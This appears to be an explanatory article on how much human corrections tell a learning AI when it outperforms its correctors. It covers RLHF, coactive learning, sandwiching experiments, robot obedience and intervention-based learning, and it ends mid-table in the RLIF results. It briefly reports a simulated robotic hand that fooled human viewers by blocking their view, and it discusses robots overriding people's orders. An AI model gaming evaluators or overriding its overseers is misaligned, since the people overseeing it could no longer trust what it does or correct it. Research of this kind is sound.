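# What human corrections convey when an AI outperforms its correctors

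## What a correction assumes about the person who gives it

Much of the behaviour people want from an AI system is hard to specify in advance, so developers train it on people's reactions to what it does. In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of a model's output. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that people find it easier to identify good behaviour than to demonstrate it, and that RLHF takes advantage of this.

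A correction is feedback that a particular output or action of an AI should have been different. The corrector is usually a person, though in many experiments a weaker model stands in for one. A translator who fixes a machine translation gives a correction, and so does a doctor who deletes a wrong diagnosis from an AI-drafted note. Both know better than the AI, at least on the point they correct. Correctors may not know better once the AI outperforms them, so it becomes unclear how much their corrections still convey.

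Other kinds of feedback demand different things of the person giving them. In a demonstration, the person does the task without reference to anything the AI did. In a rating, they score a single output, and in a comparison, they pick the better of two. Casper and colleagues point out that comparisons don't show precisely how much better the preferred output is, and that people calibrate ratings poorly. Corrections can convey more information than either, but they take more effort and depend on the evaluator's skill.

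*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "correction" more narrowly, for improved behaviour that a person supplies after the AI has acted, and uses "intervention" when the person steps in while the AI is still acting. In the broad sense, a correction need not supply anything better. A replacement correction does, by offering a full alternative such as a rewritten answer. A critique without a fix states only that something is wrong, with or without the reason. A partial correction marks or changes one part of an output without commenting on the rest.

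### Three abilities and a faulty proof

Suppose an AI writes a ten-step proof in which step 6 does not follow from the earlier steps. The correction a person can give depends on what they can do. Someone who can write a better proof can return a rewritten one. Someone who can only compare proofs needs a second proof, and can then say which is better. Someone who can find faults, but cannot fix them or compare proofs, can say "step 6 is wrong", or just "this is wrong" if they noticed only that the conclusion cannot be right.

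These four responses differ a good deal in content. A learner can work out from the rewritten proof that the original was flawed, roughly where, and how to fix it. The choice between two proofs provides none of this information. The preferred proof may also have an error, say in step 3, and a choice between two bad proofs looks the same as a choice between a good one and a bad one. "Step 6 is wrong" locates the error among the ten steps but doesn't show how to fix it or whether steps 7 to 10, which may depend on step 6, still hold. After "this is wrong," the error could be in any of the ten steps.

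Being able to do a task is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging it well. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a person who only watches and judges does not need to be able to demonstrate the task, and much of the hope of supervising very capable systems depends on this. But people also miss faults in work they could have done themselves. Most readers can summarise a passage, yet Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

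Sometimes people miss an error because of what they are shown rather than any lack of ability. Casper and colleagues describe another case, in which developers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object itself. The two movements looked the same on screen, so nobody objected.

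### From a correction to a training signal

A learning algorithm can use a correction only after someone has translated it into a claim about utility, a number for how good an output is by the standard the corrector means to teach. The claim is usually that the corrected version has higher utility than the original. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) bases a theory of learning on this inequality. Nobody has to state the utilities, and the corrected version only has to be better than the original, not the best possible.

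Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit the same idea into a general account of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, in which options with higher utility are more likely choices. When a person supplies an improved version, the options are that version and the original, and the probability of the choice is

P(correction) = exp(β·U(corrected)) / (exp(β·U(corrected)) + exp(β·U(original)))

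where U is utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The algorithm then reasons backwards, and favours those utility functions under which the observed correction was a likely thing to do. With β set to 1, a person makes a change worth two units of utility with probability 0.88, and a change that costs two units with probability 0.12.

The model therefore allows for bad corrections, but only as accidents, and it assumes that more damaging corrections are rarer. The mistakes of a corrector whom the AI outperforms may not follow this pattern. Someone who does not understand a method of proof may reject every proof that uses it, including the best ones, and the algorithm would count this consistency as strong evidence against those proofs. Casper and colleagues expect feedback on superhuman systems to be biased in ways that nobody knows how to model, which is a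 harder problem than noise.

This assumption is part of ordinary practice. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), a paper on machine translation, describes the preferences implied by translators' edits as reliable "by construction". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models chose the better of two answers and could then improve it. The resulting data rank the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last. This is a sensible way to get more out of each annotation when the editor knows the subject better than the model does.

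*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on the same edit. Developers can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original, or to reduce how much users edit its output. Suppose that step 6 of the proof was in fact sound, and the corrector replaced it with a mistake. A model trained to imitate the edit learns to write the mistake. A model trained on the preference learns to prefer the mistake to the sound step, and a model trained to reduce editing learns to avoid whatever this corrector tends to change, whether or not it was sound.

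Misra and colleagues expect edits to be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problems. That stake gives users a reason to correct well, but their theory also requires some ability. It assumes that a user starting from any response has at least a small chance of arriving at the optimal one. That chance may be zero when the system is better than the person correcting it.

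Shivaswamy and Joachims are more guarded. Their inequality holds "when such an object exists", that is, when there is something better to return. They picture the user as searching for a good answer within a limited subset of all possible answers. If the AI's output already beats everything in that subset, any replacement will be worse, and the only accurate response is to leave the output alone. (Their bounds on the learner's losses include a penalty for corrections that fall short.)

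Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked the assumption against behaviour, using data from an earlier study in which 16 students had used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results that a student had clicked on to the top of the original ranking, then used relevance judgements by five assessors to see whether this inferred correction was an improvement. It was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On most of the remainder, the clicks had left the ranking unchanged. The corrections stayed accurate when the experimenters had secretly reversed the results or swapped the top two. This is good evidence for the assumption in web search, but the experimenters only made the search engine worse, so the study doesn't show what happens when a system's results are better than anything the user would have found.

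A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a correction that is right. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which an AI product drafted the clinical note and a clinician edited it, and estimated that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that the model's inputs do not support. Many of these edits may be accurate, since the clinician may have seen a test result or spoken to a colleague. But a model that learns to write such text without access to the test result is learning to make up test results. Training models on unfiltered, partly synthetic edits modelled on the real ones brought their drafts closer to clinicians' own summaries but also increased the unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported and purely personal edits kept much of the gain and avoided most of the damage.

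### What the AI is better at

The personal edits in that study are different because they express preferences. A clinician who turns paragraphs into bullet points is showing how she wants her notes formatted, not claiming to know more medicine than the model. The model may learn to predict her preferences well, but it cannot be more of an expert on them than she is.

A person can have the authority to say what is wanted without the skill to produce it. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI for a program that lists her overdue invoices and gets one that lists her largest invoices. She can't program, but she can still say that this program does the wrong job, and her objection would be just as valid if the AI were the best programmer in the world. Authority counts for almost nothing in the ten-step proof, by contrast, because nobody gets to decide whether step 6 follows.

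Most real corrections mix the two, so a corrector can rely on authority only up to a point. The shop owner has to be able to see what the program does. If it lists overdue invoices correctly on the day she tries it but miscounts the days in a leap year, her authority over the goal doesn't help her catch the error. One person's authority also doesn't extend to what others want. Casper and colleagues report that in three projects on language models, annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness, and some surely comes from people wanting different things.

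"Outperforms" is also ambiguous between better on average and better on every case. Imagine that an AI solves 90 of 100 problems and a person solves 70, and that the person does equally well on the problems the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The person can then solve 7 of the AI's 10 failures, but fails on 27 problems that the AI gets right. If they replace the AI's answer at every disagreement, they repair 7 answers and spoil 27. If they can tell which 7 need repair, they raise the score from 90 to 97. They would have nothing to repair if the AI had solved every problem they could solve. But when the AI is only better on average, a corrector who is worse overall can still be worth listening to, provided they can find the fault in the case at hand.

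Systems that are better on average still have gaps. According to Casper and colleagues, even policies with "superhuman" performance can fail catastrophically against opponents built to exploit them. But finding these failures took a deliberate search, so their existence doesn't show that a person looking on would notice them.

### Scalable oversight and its stand-ins

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, but the term's meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) treats human judgement as reliable but scarce, so a system has to learn from little of it. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's true score is a detailed human evaluation. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a useful approximation of that score, and later that checking for visible dirt gives an approximation that is easier to get. *Measuring Progress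 on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". With such systems, more time with the person may not help, because the person's judgement is itself in doubt.

Reviewers' time is still scarce. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. They cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The two problems can look alike from outside, because a faulty output goes uncorrected whether nobody had time to read it or nobody could see the fault.

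The newer problem is awkward to study directly, because checking whether a correction was right requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or true score, and that is hard to get when the AI is better than every available judge. Experimenters therefore use stand-ins. In one, researchers train a larger language model on the imperfect labels of a smaller one. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among scalable oversight methods under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. A small model also has no authority over the goal, so the set-up can represent only a corrector's lack of skill.

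The other stand-in, "sandwiching", uses people. In this design, which Bowman and colleagues take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it and less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check at the end whether they succeeded. Bowman and colleagues specify that the non-experts understand the task and are "well aligned" but lack some crucial skill or knowledge.

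Their trial simplified this design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided, so they evidently caught some of the model's errors even where it was more accurate than they were on average.

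The comparison holds only while the non-experts are weaker than the model, so the researchers excluded one person from the results in each group of five for being too good. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four, and beat the model's best result.

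## Formal analysis of corrections that supply a better version

Shivaswamy and Joachims's theory of coactive learning is based on the idea that a corrected output is better than the original. It includes an algorithm and a proven limit on how badly the algorithm can do. When the corrector can't improve on the machine's output, the algorithm still runs, but the limit becomes too loose to be useful, and learning from the corrections can make the machine worse.

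### Learning from slightly better versions

In each round of coactive learning, the learner receives a context x, such as a search query, and shows the user an output y, such as a ranked list of pages. The user returns a version ȳ meant to be better.

The learner describes every output by a list of numbers, its features φ(x, y). One feature of a ranking might be how closely the top pages match the words of the query. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user's utility is a weighted sum of these features, U(x, y) = w\*·φ(x, y), where w\* stands for the true weights, which the learner does not know. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, keeps its own weights w, starts them at zero, and always shows the output that scores highest under them. After each correction it adds the difference between the two lists of features:

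w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

The weight on a feature goes up if the user's version has more of that feature than the learner's version, and goes down if it has less.

How fast this works depends on how much better the user's version is. Shivaswamy and Joachims call a correction α-informative when

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α·(U(y\*) − U(y)) − ξ

Here y\* is the best possible output, so U(y\*) − U(y) is the room for improvement. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, is the share of that room the user's correction should cover, and the slack ξ, which is never negative, is the amount by which the correction falls short. Suppose α is 0.5 and the learner's output lies 0.4 below the best. The user should then improve it by 0.2, and an improvement of only 0.15 needs a slack of 0.05. Any correction satisfies the condition with enough slack, so the condition only measures how far each correction falls short. The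 algorithm does not need to know α or ξ.

The learner's regret in a round is the room for improvement it left, U(y\*) − U(y). Over T rounds, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

average regret ≤ (1/(αT))·Σξ + 2R‖w\*‖/(α√T)

where Σξ is the total slack, R is an upper limit on the length of any list of features (treated as a vector) and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weights. The second term shrinks as the rounds go by, and halves each time their number quadruples. The first term is the average slack divided by α. It shrinks only if the corrections get better.

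In the proof, each correction moves w by at most 2R, and never in a direction that the current weights already favour, because the learner showed its own top-scoring output. After T rounds, the length of w is therefore at most 2R√T. Each correction also changes the dot product of w and w\*, which measures their agreement, by the utility that the user gained, U(ȳ) − U(y). Since a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, the total gain from all corrections is at most 2R√T·‖w\*‖. If the gap stayed large and the user kept covering a fixed share of it, the total gain would eventually exceed this limit, so the gap has to close.

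Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general, and that the condition only has to hold on average over the user's possible responses. In simulations on ranking data from Yahoo, regret approached zero both when α was 1 and when it was 0.1, and regret in the two cases differed by much less than a factor of ten. Regret levelled off above zero when the simulated user followed human relevance ratings that no set of weights could fit exactly.

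The experimenters computed the simulated users' corrections directly from the utilities or ratings. In a test with film recommendations, the simulated user returned a film rated one step higher than the one recommended, or the same film if it already had the top rating. Such a user always finds an improvement when one exists and never mistakes a worse film for a better one, which may not be true of real correctors.

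### When the machine's version is better

Suppose the best possible output has utility 1, the machine's output has 0.9, and the user replaces it with a version worth 0.8. With α at 0.5, the correction should have raised utility by 0.05 but instead lowered it by 0.1, so the slack is 0.15. Divided by α, it adds 0.30 to the limit on regret, although the machine's actual regret in that round was 0.1. If every round went like this, the theory would guarantee only that average regret stays below 0.30 plus a shrinking remainder, which is too loose to be useful for a machine whose regret is already 0.1.

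Changing α doesn't restore the guarantee. When the user's version is worse than the machine's by d, the round contributes the machine's regret plus d/α, which is always more than the regret. Even with α at 1, the example contributes 0.20. The guarantee fails because its proof limits how much utility the corrections can add in total, and corrections that subtract utility satisfy that limit however well or badly the machine performs.

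A user who cannot find anything better might instead return the output unchanged. The difference between the two lists of features is then zero, so the weights stay the same and the machine learns nothing about its remaining regret of 0.1. The round adds exactly that regret to the limit.

A correction that returns a worse version does damage, because it lowers the agreement between the machine's weights and the true ones. Suppose that outputs have two features, accuracy and familiarity, and that only accuracy counts towards true utility. The machine starts with a weight of 1 on accuracy and, mistakenly, 0.2 on familiarity. It shows an output worth 0.9, and the user replaces it with a more familiar one worth 0.8. The update lowers the weight on accuracy to 0.9 and raises the weight on familiarity to 0.5, which reduces the agreement with the true weights by 0.1.

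| Output | Accuracy (true utility) | Familiarity | Machine's score before | Machine's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Machine's | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| User's | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

The next time this context comes up, the machine shows the user's version. The user returns it unchanged, so learning stops. One correction has doubled the machine's regret, but the result looks like success to an observer because the user no longer corrects anything.

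*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extended the α-informative condition to other kinds of feedback, including choices between two actions and rough instructions such as "avoid doors". The action that the feedback favours must be an improvement but need not be the best one. The experiments used a small simulated car that followed paths through houses. The teachers were programs that knew the true cost of every action. They corrected the car only when its action's cost exceeded the lowest available by more than a set threshold, so the end of corrections did not show that the car was choosing the best actions.

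With low thresholds, the car learned to keep away from stairs and chairs. With high thresholds, it followed the path but ignored the stairs and chairs, and it could not improve because the teacher had stopped correcting it. Schmittle and colleagues interpret the threshold as how picky the teacher is, but even a picky teacher would stop correcting at the same point if they could not see the smaller faults.

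The analysis of user edits by Misra and colleagues assumes that users have some chance of arriving at the optimal response. It gives no useful guarantee in the same situation, because its upper bound on the learner's regret goes to infinity as the smallest such chance approaches zero.

### How much to read into a correction

A coactive learner infers from a correction only that the user's version is better than the one it replaced. Methods that infer more can learn faster from a skilled corrector, but they are also misled more when the corrector is unskilled.

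Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of correction with real people in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, teaching two robots to move objects at a grocery checkout and in a household. Users could choose a better trajectory from a ranked list, move the robot's arm by hand to correct one point on its path, or drag that point in a simulator. They did not have to demonstrate a whole movement, which is hard to do with a many-jointed arm.

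Jain and colleagues compared their coactive learner with one that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory. They scored each robot's top choice against expert ratings, where 1 meant it was as good as the best available, and averaged the scores over 20 rounds of feedback. The coactive learner scored 0.89 at the checkout and 0.85 in the household, while the learner that took corrections to be optimal scored 0.45 and 0.54. A planner that avoided collisions but ignored preferences scored 0.40 and 0.38. Jain and colleagues attribute the gap between the two learners to the contradictory examples that accumulate when a learner treats successive partial improvements as optimal. The two learners also updated their weights by different procedures, which may account for some of the gap.

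They also ran a small user study, in which five people trained the checkout robot on ten tasks. Training took 5.5 minutes per task on average, and after about five corrections, the users rated the robot's movements above those of a system trained on expert ratings. But the users were well placed to correct the robot, because they could see when it lifted a carton of eggs too high or swung a knife towards someone, and they decided for themselves how they wanted it to move. The study shows that people can improve on a robot's movements without being able to demonstrate the ideal one, but it doesn't test people whom the robot outperforms.

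Jeon and colleagues treat the same issue as a question about the options a person had. In their account of physical corrections, someone who pushes a robot's arm has chosen one push from all the pushes they could have given. Each push stands for a trajectory, which the robot works out by bending its planned path smoothly through the new position. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior probability for each utility function by the probability of this push under that function and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

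If the options are all possible pushes, the correction is evidence that the new trajectory is better than every alternative the person could have produced. If the options are only the original and the improved version, it is evidence only that the improved version is better than the original. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that has to guess the options can guess wrong, and may then infer the wrong utility. This seems especially likely when the machine is better at the task than the person, because it may count good solutions the person never thought of among their options and conclude that the person rejected them all.

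Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a robot could learn from the type of feedback a person chooses. If someone switches the robot off when they could have corrected it, the robot may infer that stopping was the more appropriate response. That inference is sound if the person could have done either, but someone who switches the robot off because they don't know how to fix its behaviour hasn't shown that they prefer stopping it to correcting it.

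### How much one judgement conveys

Even a single comparison can convey a lot or almost nothing, depending on how often the corrector is right. Suppose that two versions are equally likely to be the better one, and that a corrector picks the better one with probability p, whichever it is. The information in the judgement, in bits, is

1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

One bit would settle the question. A corrector who is right 90% of the time conveys about 0.53 bits, one who is right 75% of the time conveys 0.19, and one who is right 60% of the time conveys 0.03. At 50%, the judgement conveys nothing. A small drop in accuracy can therefore remove much of the information. About 18 independent judgements at 60% accuracy carry as much information as one at 90%.

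The formula gives the same value for 10% accuracy as for 90%, so a corrector who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, as long as the learner knows which it has. Knowing the corrector's accuracy also matters when it varies from case to case. Suppose a corrector is right 90% of the time on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, with equally many of each. A learner that can tell the cases apart gets 0.27 bits per judgement on average, while one that knows only the overall accuracy of 70% gets 0.12.

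A learner that overrates its correctors can end up worse off than if it had ignored them. Suppose a machine's version is better than a proposed replacement in 900 of 1,000 cases. Two people judge each pair, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Both will wrongly favour the replacement in 144 of the 900 cases and rightly favour it in 36 of the other 100.

If the learner assumes that each person is right 90% of the time, it starts from odds of 1 to 9 in favour of the replacement and multiplies them by 9 for each of the two votes, which gives 9 to 1. It adopts the replacement in all 180 cases, making 144 outputs worse and 36 better. A learner that uses the true accuracy multiplies the odds by only 1.5 for each vote and arrives at 1 to 4, or 20%, which matches the share of the 180 replacements that are better. It therefore keeps its own version, and would adopt the replacement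 only if at least six people agreed on it.

A learner that knows the error rate can always give a weak judgement little weight, so on average the judgement cannot hurt it. But the calculation multiplies the votes together, which is valid only if people's errors are independent. If six people share the same misconception, their agreement is worth little more than one vote. Measuring the error rate also requires ground truth on similar cases.

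Jeon and colleagues propose that a learner that can choose what kind of feedback to request should pick the kind with the highest expected information. In their simulations, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. The calculation assumes a level of reliability for the person, so any mistake in that assumption affects the result.

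### Orders from an imperfect person

A machine can nevertheless learn to outperform a person from that person's imperfect instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that receives an order in every round and may follow it or do something else. The person and the robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows which features of an outcome matter and how much. Like the choices in Jeon and colleagues' model, the person's orders are "noisily rational", meaning that the person is more likely to order better actions.

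An obedient robot carries out each order, so it performs exactly as well as the person does. A robot can instead use all the orders so far to estimate the person's weights, then take the action that is best under that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that this second robot never does worse in expectation than the obedient one if it has a correct model of the person and its estimate is the average of the possible weights, each counted by its probability given the orders. The two robots behave identically only if the person always gives the best order.

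The robot gains its advantage by pooling evidence from many orders. A person who often picks a second-best action still picks good actions more often than bad ones, so over many rounds the errors average out and the robot can infer the person's preferences. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when it is optimal. The more error-prone the person, the more the robot eventually gains over obedience, although this takes longer because each order is weaker evidence.

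This result is encouraging, but pooling orders does not cancel consistent mistakes. The user in the familiarity example always prefers familiar outputs, so more orders would make the robot more confident in the error.

Milli and colleagues also examined robots with a wrong model of the person. One robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable, and ignores prior beliefs. Misjudging how noisy the person is does not change this robot's actions, because the mistake multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the best action unchanged. The same mistake can change the actions of a robot that averages over possible weights, because that robot balances the orders against its prior beliefs.

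This is consistent with the example of the 1,000 cases, where overrating the correctors did great harm because their unreliable votes outweighed a well-founded prior belief that the machine's version was better. A maximum likelihood learner has no prior belief to outweigh, so its actions don't depend on the assumed noise level. Those actions can still be bad, because the learner nearly always carries out a person's first order, however unreliable the person is. Milli and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it makes the robot err on the side of obedience while it knows little. But a machine that already has good reasons for its choice would be discarding them if it learned this way.

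Missing a feature that the person cares about is a more serious problem for the robot. Suppose a delivery robot has no concept of noise, and its owner keeps ordering it to take a longer route past fewer bedrooms. The robot treats the orders as mistakes and overrides them. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than a robot with the correct model, but they eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few.

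They also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys unconditionally for a trial period and checks how often its maximum likelihood estimate, fitted to a single order, would have led it to the action it was ordered to take. With the right features, the two should match nearly every time, since some set of preferences will justify almost any order. If they don't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the plain maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test assumes that people rarely give orders that no preferences could justify. A person facing a task well beyond their ability might give many such orders, and the robot would take this as a reason to obey them.

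Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but lean towards obedience as long as their models of people are unreliable. When a machine should obey is still an open question. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe and not very useful, but that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not always accept a refusal.

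### When the person names a missing feature

If the learner lacks a feature, it can also ask the person what is missing. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) added this step to coactive learning. In one example, a system plans a trip to New York and the user replaces a visit to Central Park with one to the Museum of Modern Art. From the correction alone, the system might infer a general preference for museums. When it asks for the reason, the user explains that they prefer to be indoors in winter. The system adds "indoor activity in winter" to its list of features with a weight of zero, then updates all its weights in the usual way.

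Explaining a correction takes effort, so the algorithm prompts the user for a reason only when its current features cannot account for the user's corrections. It tests this after each correction by checking whether any set of weights on those features would rank every corrected version above the original.

The earlier limit on average regret gains one more term, the average of η divided by α. Teso and colleagues define η for each round as the part of the user's improvement that comes from features the learner does not yet have. If a correction raises utility by 0.3, and 0.25 of that comes from being indoors in winter, then η is 0.25 until the learner acquires that feature. A large η means that the user has made a real improvement, but mostly for reasons the learner's current features do not capture.

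Teso and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In one task, 50 features determined how good an option was, and the learner began with two of them. For the median user, it reached the best option after 41 rounds, when it had about 30 features. An ordinary coactive learner that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds, and learners with a fixed random selection of up to 80% of the features never reached it. In a harder task, planning trips between ten cities in Trentino, the method acquired around 20 features and from about the 50th round performed about as well as a learner that had started with about 75.

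An explanation can therefore convey something that no number of corrections without explanations would. It relies on the person's authority over what they want rather than on skill at planning trips. The simulated users knew their preferences perfectly because they had access to all the features and their true weights. Apart from a little random noise, their corrections were real improvements, and the users were most likely to name the features that contributed most.

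The rule for when to ask becomes unreliable with less capable users, because mistaken corrections can also be impossible to reconcile with any set of weights. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy user might cause the algorithm to ask for a reason in every round, although they did not see this happen. Users can usually give a reason for a mistaken correction too, and the learner would then add a feature that makes the mistake look consistent.

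## Proofs and simulations of objections without a better version

A corrector who can't improve on a machine's output may still notice that something is wrong with it. Coactive learning can't learn from such a corrector, who doesn't supply a second version. After a bare objection, the machine has to find a better output by itself, and if its first output was probably right, searching for another may leave it with a worse one.

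### When an objection should change the answer

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model's first answer to a question is right with probability a, and its second choice is right with probability b. The corrector sees only the first answer and rejects it with probability t if it is wrong and f if it is right.

If the model switches to its second choice after every rejection, it gains when the first answer was wrong, the corrector rejected it and the second choice is right, which happens with probability b·t. It loses when the corrector rejected a right answer, which happens with probability a·f. Switching therefore helps only if

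t/f > a/b

The corrector has to be more discriminating when the model is better. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.35, the corrector must reject wrong answers about 1.7 times as often as right ones. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.08, that ratio must be about 11.

Suppose a corrector rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the weaker model switches to its second choice after each rejection, its accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. If the stronger model does the same, its accuracy falls from 90% to about 77%. The stronger model should keep its answer, because after a rejection that answer is still right 75% of the time, while its second choice is right only 20% of the time. The rejections can still help the stronger model's developers choose which answers to send to a second reviewer, since the 24% of answers that are rejected contain 60% of the errors.

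The condition also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, b is 1 − a, and a reliable "no" reveals the correct answer. On an open-ended task, the second choice is one of many alternatives, so b can be much lower. If a stays at 0.6 but b is only 0.1, the ratio has to exceed 6 instead of 1.7.

All this assumes that t does not depend on which alternative is right, which may be false in practice. Correctors may easily notice absurd answers, which a model tends to give when it has no good alternative, but miss subtle errors where its second choice would have been right. If the corrector catches only 30% of the wrong answers for which the weaker model's second choice is right, switching to the second choice lowers that model's accuracy from 60% to 58.5%. This holds however many answers the corrector rejects where both choices are wrong.

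### Interruptions as a penalty

A system that acts many times doesn't have to respond to each objection separately. It can try different things and keep doing whatever draws the fewest objections. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to robots. People often correct robots through interventions, in which they take control for a while and then hand it back.

Most methods of learning from interventions imitate the person. The simplest kind of imitation, behavioural cloning, trains a robot on a fixed set of demonstrations. Small errors then carry the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors. DAgger deals with this by letting the robot act, then asking an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert takes over whenever they see fit, and the robot learns to copy what they do. Both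 methods assume the expert's actions are close to the best possible.

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a self-driving car hits something. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid such situations, and it can infer this from the driver's intervention, even though the action itself was poor.

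Their method, RLIF, gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the robot to collect as much reward as possible over time. The penalty lowers the estimated value of that step and, to a lesser degree, of the steps that led up to it. The robot needs no other measure of success. The person may steer for a few steps after intervening, and the robot learns from these steps too, but it earns no reward for copying them.

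Most of the experiments used a simulated corrector with separate abilities to act and to judge. One policy chose the corrector's own actions, and a value function, which estimates how well things will go after a given action, decided when to intervene. In a situation s,

P(intervene) = β if Q(s, corrector's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

where Q is the value function and δ is the shortfall that the corrector tolerates. Luo and colleagues set β at around 0.95. Such a corrector interrupts actions they consider bad 19 times as often as other actions, which would satisfy even the stricter of the two break-even conditions. But the corrector's value function defines which actions count as bad, and it may be mistaken.

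### The guarantee and its limits

Luo and colleagues compare how far RLIF and DAgger can end up below the best possible policy. Write V\* for the expected total reward of that policy, V_act for that of the corrector's own policy, and V_judge for that of the policy by which the corrector judges. The limits are

RLIF: gap ≤ min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: gap ≤ V\* − V_act + δε/(1 − γ)

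Here ε is the share of steps on which the learned policy differs from the corrector's policy. RLIF compares the learned policy with two such policies, and ε is the larger share. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the best possible score is 100, and the corrector would score 20 doing the task but judges by a standard that would score 85. Ignoring the last term, the gap is at most 15 for RLIF and at most 80 for DAgger. The last term can be large even if the corrector tolerates only small faults, because small faults add up over a long task. With δ at 0.1, ε at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, it adds 5 points.

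The limit does not guarantee any improvement for a system that already scores 90, 10 points below the best, because the theorem would still hold if training on the corrector's interventions lowered that score to 85. A learner can therefore use a corrector's judgement to far exceed the corrector's own skill, but the theorem gives no reason to expect progress beyond that judgement.

One of the theorem's assumptions fits this example badly. Luo and colleagues assume that the corrector does not interrupt a robot that acts as they would, apart from the random interruptions built into the rule. A robot that copied this corrector would then earn the highest reward available, with a true score of 20, and training might produce such a robot. The theorem can hold for that robot only if the last term is at least 65, which cancels RLIF's whole advantage over DAgger.

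The 15-point figure does follow without this assumption if the corrector interrupts whenever the robot falls more than δ short of the judging standard, even when they would have made the same mistake themselves. Teachers and sports coaches often do this. The proof uses a similar rule, but the simulated corrector in the experiments intervened only when their own action looked better than the robot's, so the theorem only weakly supports the experimental results.

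### How well it worked

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated tasks that included hopping on one leg, walking on two, and turning a pen with a robotic hand. They scaled the hopping and walking scores so that 100 matches a reference expert's score, and scored the pen task by success rate. The table shows results with the weakest corrector on each task.

| Task | Corrector's own score | RLIF | RLIF with interventions at random times | HG-DAgger | Cloning without interventions |
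|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |

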